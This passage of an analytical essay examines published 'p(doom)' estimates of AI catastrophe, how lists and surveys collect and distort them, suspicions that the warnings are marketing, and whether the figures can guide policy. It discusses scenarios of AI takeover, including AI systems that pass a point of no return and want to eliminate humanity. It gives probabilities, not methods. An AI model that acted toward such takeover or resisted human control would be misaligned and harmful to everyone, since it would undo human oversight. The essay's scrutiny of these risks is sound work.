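| Amodei | 10–25% (June 2026; the interviewer's figure, which he did not dispute) | civilisational collapse |
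| Altman | no number; "above 0%" on lists (October 2025) | not defined |
| Hassabis | no number; "above 0%" on lists (February 2024) | not defined |
| Clark | "non-zero" (May 2026) | death of everyone on the planet |
| Musk | 10–20% (undated) | lists give no definition |
| Legg | about 5–50% (2011) | lists give no definition |
| Mann | 0–10% (July 2025) | lists give no definition |
| LeCun | below 0.01% (2024) | AI wiping us out |
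| Andreessen | 0% (by June 2024) | lists give no definition |

### The suspicion that the warnings are marketing

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. It had filed confidentially in June 2026, and Nolan reported that it aimed to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. Anyone who warns that a product might end the world also tells investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Critics were calling this "doom marketing" well before September. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the charge in June, when Anthropic suggested, days after its filing, that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

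The dates are evidence against the crudest version of the charge, that Anthropic invented the warnings to sell shares. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that it wasn't confident AI would go well. Amodei gave his first figure four months later, and Legg gave his in 2011. But Anthropic already needed investors in 2023, and raised $450 million that May, so the dates don't rule out a commercial motive.

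Amodei toned down his warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Altman made a similar change, as their companies headed for the stock market, according to Ma (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. On jobs, at least, this is the opposite of what one would expect if alarm helped to sell shares. The Future of Life Institute had already noted Altman's more optimistic tone in its *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). That year he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

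Executives' public statements may understate what they believe. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reported. Marks is well placed to know, but he gave no figures, and the few public ones don't clearly fit this pattern. Mann, a founder, gave a lower range than Hubinger, ending where Hubinger's estimate begins.

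Some of those warning about AI had little to gain. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, and so no longer benefited from a higher valuation, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC that week that a 10% risk of human extinction was a not unreasonable estimate. People on the other side of the argument have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly played down extinction while spending or making vast sums on AI.

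In October 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic's prospectus listed the end of humanity as a risk factor. Companies must disclose serious risks before they sell shares, and investors can sue over an omission, so lawyers have reason to include even remote risks. The disclosure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that Anthropic considers this outcome likely.

Ma reported that in an August 2026 post, Amodei denied having been too negative and argued that honesty about the risks is right in itself and may also be better for public trust than ignoring them. If he is right, a sincere executive and a calculating one would issue the same warnings, which makes his motives harder to judge.

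Proof that the estimates are sincere would not make them accurate. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but sincere people can be badly wrong, and a risk that a company exaggerated for profit could still turn out to be real. The attention his post received does not strengthen its case either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the post with Leike's similar resignation post of May 2024, which drew only 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributed much of the difference to timing, since the public had meanwhile turned against data centres, and to repetition, which makes claims seem more plausible. Repetition has the same effect on false claims as on true ones.

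## The lists that collect these figures, and whether the numbers mean anything

Most people come across p(doom) figures in lists, without the interviews and posts they came from. When Hubinger's warning spread in September 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher looked the term up on Wikipedia. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) reported 10–25% as Amodei's "apparent probability of something bad happening". Amodei had been talking about a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, but Wikipedia's table has no column for the event each figure refers to.

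### Three lists

In March 2023, Scott Alexander included eight figures in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* to show how much people who worry about AI disagree. Six belonged to individuals and two to groups of researchers, and they ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to above 90% for Yudkowsky. Alexander warned that the list wrongly made everyone except Yudkowsky look as if they were at 50% or below, because he couldn't think of other famous pessimists who had given a number.

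PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, keeps a longer list. In May 2026, its *List of p(doom) values* had 22 named people and four group estimates, apparently in descending order, with familiar dangers in between for comparison. One is a single pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which kills about 17% of the time with one bullet in six chambers. Ten pulls, spinning the cylinder each time, kill with a probability of 1 − (5/6)^10, or 84%. These odds can be calculated from the number of bullets and chambers, but nobody can check the p(doom) estimates that way. LeCun is the only named sceptic with an estimate near zero. The page ends with an appeal to join the campaign.

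Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, is on his own list, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His p(doom) must therefore be 40%, but it would be much higher without a pause. If a pause accounts for 40 of the 60 points, only 20 are left for avoiding doom without one. His probability of doom without a pause is then 40 out of 40 + 20, or 67%.

Volunteers edit Wikipedia's table, which had 39 entries on 5 December 2026. They add people who have said something quotable in public, whatever their expertise. The table includes the journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton and the live streamer Destiny, but not Alexander, Krakovna, the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, or anyone from a Chinese AI company. The most clearly defined estimate is from a little-known software engineer called 15, who put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at less than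 1%, allowing for the prevention efforts he expected.

### What a single column leaves out

Alexander's list gives Christiano's estimate as 10–20%, while Wikipedia gives it as 50%. Alexander wrote before Christiano published his breakdown, but the 10–20% range is close to the breakdown's two narrower totals. Wikipedia's editors rounded up the broadest total. Their footnote of definitions wrongly gives about 20% for human extinction, when Christiano's 20% was for most humans dying. Wikipedia's table also leaves out both of his 2026 estimates.

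Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, has an entry of 10–90%, but he didn't give that range as his own estimate. In a 2022 essay he imagined that someone would develop transformative AI very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that case under 10% or over 90%, views he found overconfident. Alexander had given him 50%, "on a somewhat related question", and PauseAI ranks him among the people at 50%, apparently by taking the middle of the range.

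The dates are unreliable too. Legg's 2011 answer is dated 23 May 2025, the day an editor retrieved the page. Amodei's entry combines his 2023 range with the date in 2025 when he said 25%. Nine entries have no date.

Aaronson's 2% and his later 5–50% are answers to different questions, so they don't necessarily show that his estimate rose. The 2% first came from a misreading of his remark that he might accept a 2% risk of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger from AI. When Mowshowitz asked why he put it so low, he gave a real estimate in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He thought there was about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity", and at least as high a chance that it would play a central role in saving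 humanity.

That December, in *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson described the 2% more narrowly, as the probability of the classic scenario in which a superintelligence wipes people out while pursuing a goal such as making paperclips. He put "a much higher probability" on catastrophes in which AI was one cause among several, since he expected AI to be involved in almost everything people do, including their wars. The 5–50% he gave on a podcast in October 2026 covers this broader kind of event, so comparing it with the 2% doesn't show whether he has become more worried since 2023.

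Aaronson also joked that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50% that his friends in the AI risk community would consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends would, so that both groups would sneer at him equally. The geometric mean is indeed about 2.2%, the square root of 0.5 × 0.001. The ordinary average is about 25%, so splitting the difference between two camps can give very different answers depending on the kind of average used.

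A reader can lose the conditions even when the original source is only a click away. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, put Alexander's probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. The one in three is from March 2023. The one in five comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post in which Alexander gave several estimates. He defined a point of no return, after which people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. At the current level of safety work, he thought there was a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass that point would want to do so. If companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage, he put it at 50%. If the AI systems left humanity alive, he saw a further 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential. At current effort, his probability of existential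 catastrophe, given that AI passes the point of no return, is therefore

20% + 80% × 30% = 44%.

A list could give Alexander's p(doom) as 20%, 44% or 50% and cite the same post for each. In the scenario Alexander calls most likely, AI passes the point of no return in roughly the late 2030s or early 2040s, although Pinker wrote that Alexander had not given dates.

### Who gets asked

People are on these lists because they volunteered a number or because an interviewer pressed them for one. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asks guests for their P(doom), and four of Wikipedia's entries cite his show. Most interviewers get less detail than he got from one returning guest, an economist. When Shapira asked for an updated figure, the economist distinguished between total extinction, which he had earlier put at 0.1%, and the collapse of civilisation, which he had thought perhaps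 ten times as likely.

Ten of the 39 entries in Wikipedia's list are at 70% or above. The median is 20%, leaving out Altman and Hassabis, who gave no number, and taking the middle of each range and the lower of Hinton's two estimates. This is a poor summary of expert opinion, because the entries cover different events and nobody chose the people to be representative. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary technology, for example, has little reason to work out a p(doom), and podcasters have little reason to ask them for one.

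Surveys avoid part of the problem, because the organisers decide whom to ask before they know the answers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 14.4%. Reporters can accurately cite either figure, although the mean is nearly three times the median.

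The wording of the question also mattered. AI Impacts asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, with no time limit, and the median rose to 10%. It asked a third group how likely the outcome was to result from future AI advances in general, also with no time limit, and the median was 5%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Naming a mechanism apparently makes a disaster seem more probable, though no individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered each question.

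In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people who worked on the long-term risks of AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The mean answer was about 30%, which is probably where Alexander got the same figure for "the average person working in AI alignment". But the question covers more than extinction. *Taboo P(doom)* gives the extreme example of a future in which humanity misses out on 99.99% of the possible value but everyone who is born has a very good life. Some of the 44 may have included futures like that in their estimates.

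The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 people estimated the risk from several threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was well under 1%.

| Survey | Who answered | Event and period | Mean | Median |
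|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | future drastically less valuable, for lack of safety research; no time limit | about 30% | 20% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | superforecasters | extinction from AI by 2100 | not given here | 0.38% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | specialists in AI | extinction from AI by 2100 | not given here | 3% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | specialists in existential risk generally | extinction from AI by 2100 | not given here | 4.75% |
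| AI Impacts, 2023 | published AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

The people with the best forecasting records were the least worried. Perhaps the forecasters are better at judging probabilities, or perhaps the specialists know something they don't. The specialists are also a self-selected group, since people who already think extinction is likely are more inclined to make a career of studying it. The samples don't show which explanation is right.

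### Estimates with no track record

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hubinger had nothing comparable to the earlier outbreaks that epidemiologists could study during the pandemic. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging many experts' hunches only produces another hunch.

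Waiting to see what happens will do little to separate good estimates from bad ones, because nobody could check them after an extinction and survival would be only weak evidence. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives until then, the first person will have assigned a probability of 90% to what happened and the second 99%. The ratio is 1.1, so the outcome would barely favour the second estimate.

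A probability can describe a belief even when it isn't based on a frequency. Someone about to toss a bent coin, with no idea which side it favours, should give heads 50%, just as they would for a fair coin they had tossed a thousand times. They know much less about the bent coin, so they will revise their estimate faster once they see it land. In a 2024 essay defending probabilities for one-off events, Alexander made the same general point, that a probability doesn't have to convey how much information someone has. Gold accepts that such numbers can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but objects that the public takes them for measurements.

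A lack of evidence also doesn't make the risk small. In 2009 Aaronson said that, for all he knew, human-level AI might be thousands of years away, and he thought he was being radically uncertain. He later decided this was a mistake, because he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change and hadn't questioned the assumption that things would stay much the same. Someone who rejects every p(doom) as baseless and then acts as if the risk were zero makes a similar mistake.

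Forecasting smaller disasters can also answer part of the objection. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who showed how vague many experts' predictions are. In it, AI systems forecast whether AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing that tenth at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People will be able to check the forecasts for smaller losses, and a forecaster that does badly on those deserves less trust on the largest. A good record on smaller losses would be weaker evidence of skill on the largest, since an AI takeover might not resemble an accident that kills a thousand people.

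### Borrowed authority and vague terms

Shendruk argued that when a famous researcher gives a p(doom), the speaker's reputation takes the place of the missing data. She quoted the AI Impacts researchers admitting that experts on a subject often forecast badly. Harford pointed out that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation, and doubted that swapping p(doom) figures was a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He told the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think about what form the computers would take, so even a perfect forecast of demand would not have prepared it for laptops.

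The story is a good argument for describing how a catastrophe might happen as well as how likely it is, but not for leaving out the number. Gold suggests that AI researchers should warn the public without giving one. If Hubinger had written only that AI could kill everyone, though, readers would have trusted him for the same reasons and had to guess whether he meant 0.1% or 90%. He could have reduced the false authority more directly by saying how he arrived at his figure and how unsure he was of it, as Christiano did.

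Words such as "possible" also hide disagreements. LeCun, Amodei and Yudkowsky could all agree that an AI catastrophe is possible, but their figures run from below 0.01% to above 95%, a ratio of more than 9,000. They differ in what they mean by catastrophe and in what they assume, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

Vague definitions still cause a lot of confusion, even among critics of p(doom). Shendruk defined the term as the probability of human extinction, then listed Amodei's 10–25%, which also covers other outcomes. She also gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030 instead of 2036. King wants people to stop using the term because it has so many meanings, but he still favours explicit probabilities. He advises people to state exactly which events they mean when they talk to someone comfortable with probability, and to use ordinary language with everyone else. He also worries that people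 concerned about AI now treat a high p(doom) as a sign of belonging to the group, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Defining the event more carefully would not remove that incentive.

### Whether governments should use them

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, warned against treating speculation as measurement. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, and insurers have records of past accidents, but people who forecast extinction from AI have neither. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion, even though nobody can rule it out.

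Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed their case as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. That reply misses part of the point, because a person can reasonably believe the risk is 20% without having given a government good enough grounds to restrict the work of people who believe it is 0.1%.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, gave a better answer in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities let people track who has been right about AI progress and that governments can use them alongside scenarios and other evidence. Officials who ignore the numbers still have to judge the risk somehow. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argued that policies restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about the probability of something that has never happened.

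The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right if he meant 0.1 percentage points, but cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of its value would save only about 800,000. Saving either number of lives would easily justify a research institute, but nobody knows how to measure whether the institute's work would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points or by a millionth of that.

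A government can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how high the risk would have to be to justify a policy. If a 0.1% risk is enough to justify mandatory testing of new models, officials don't need to decide whether Amodei or Ord has the better estimate. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would sacrifice far more than testing would if the danger turned out to be small, so the case for a ban could depend on whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%.
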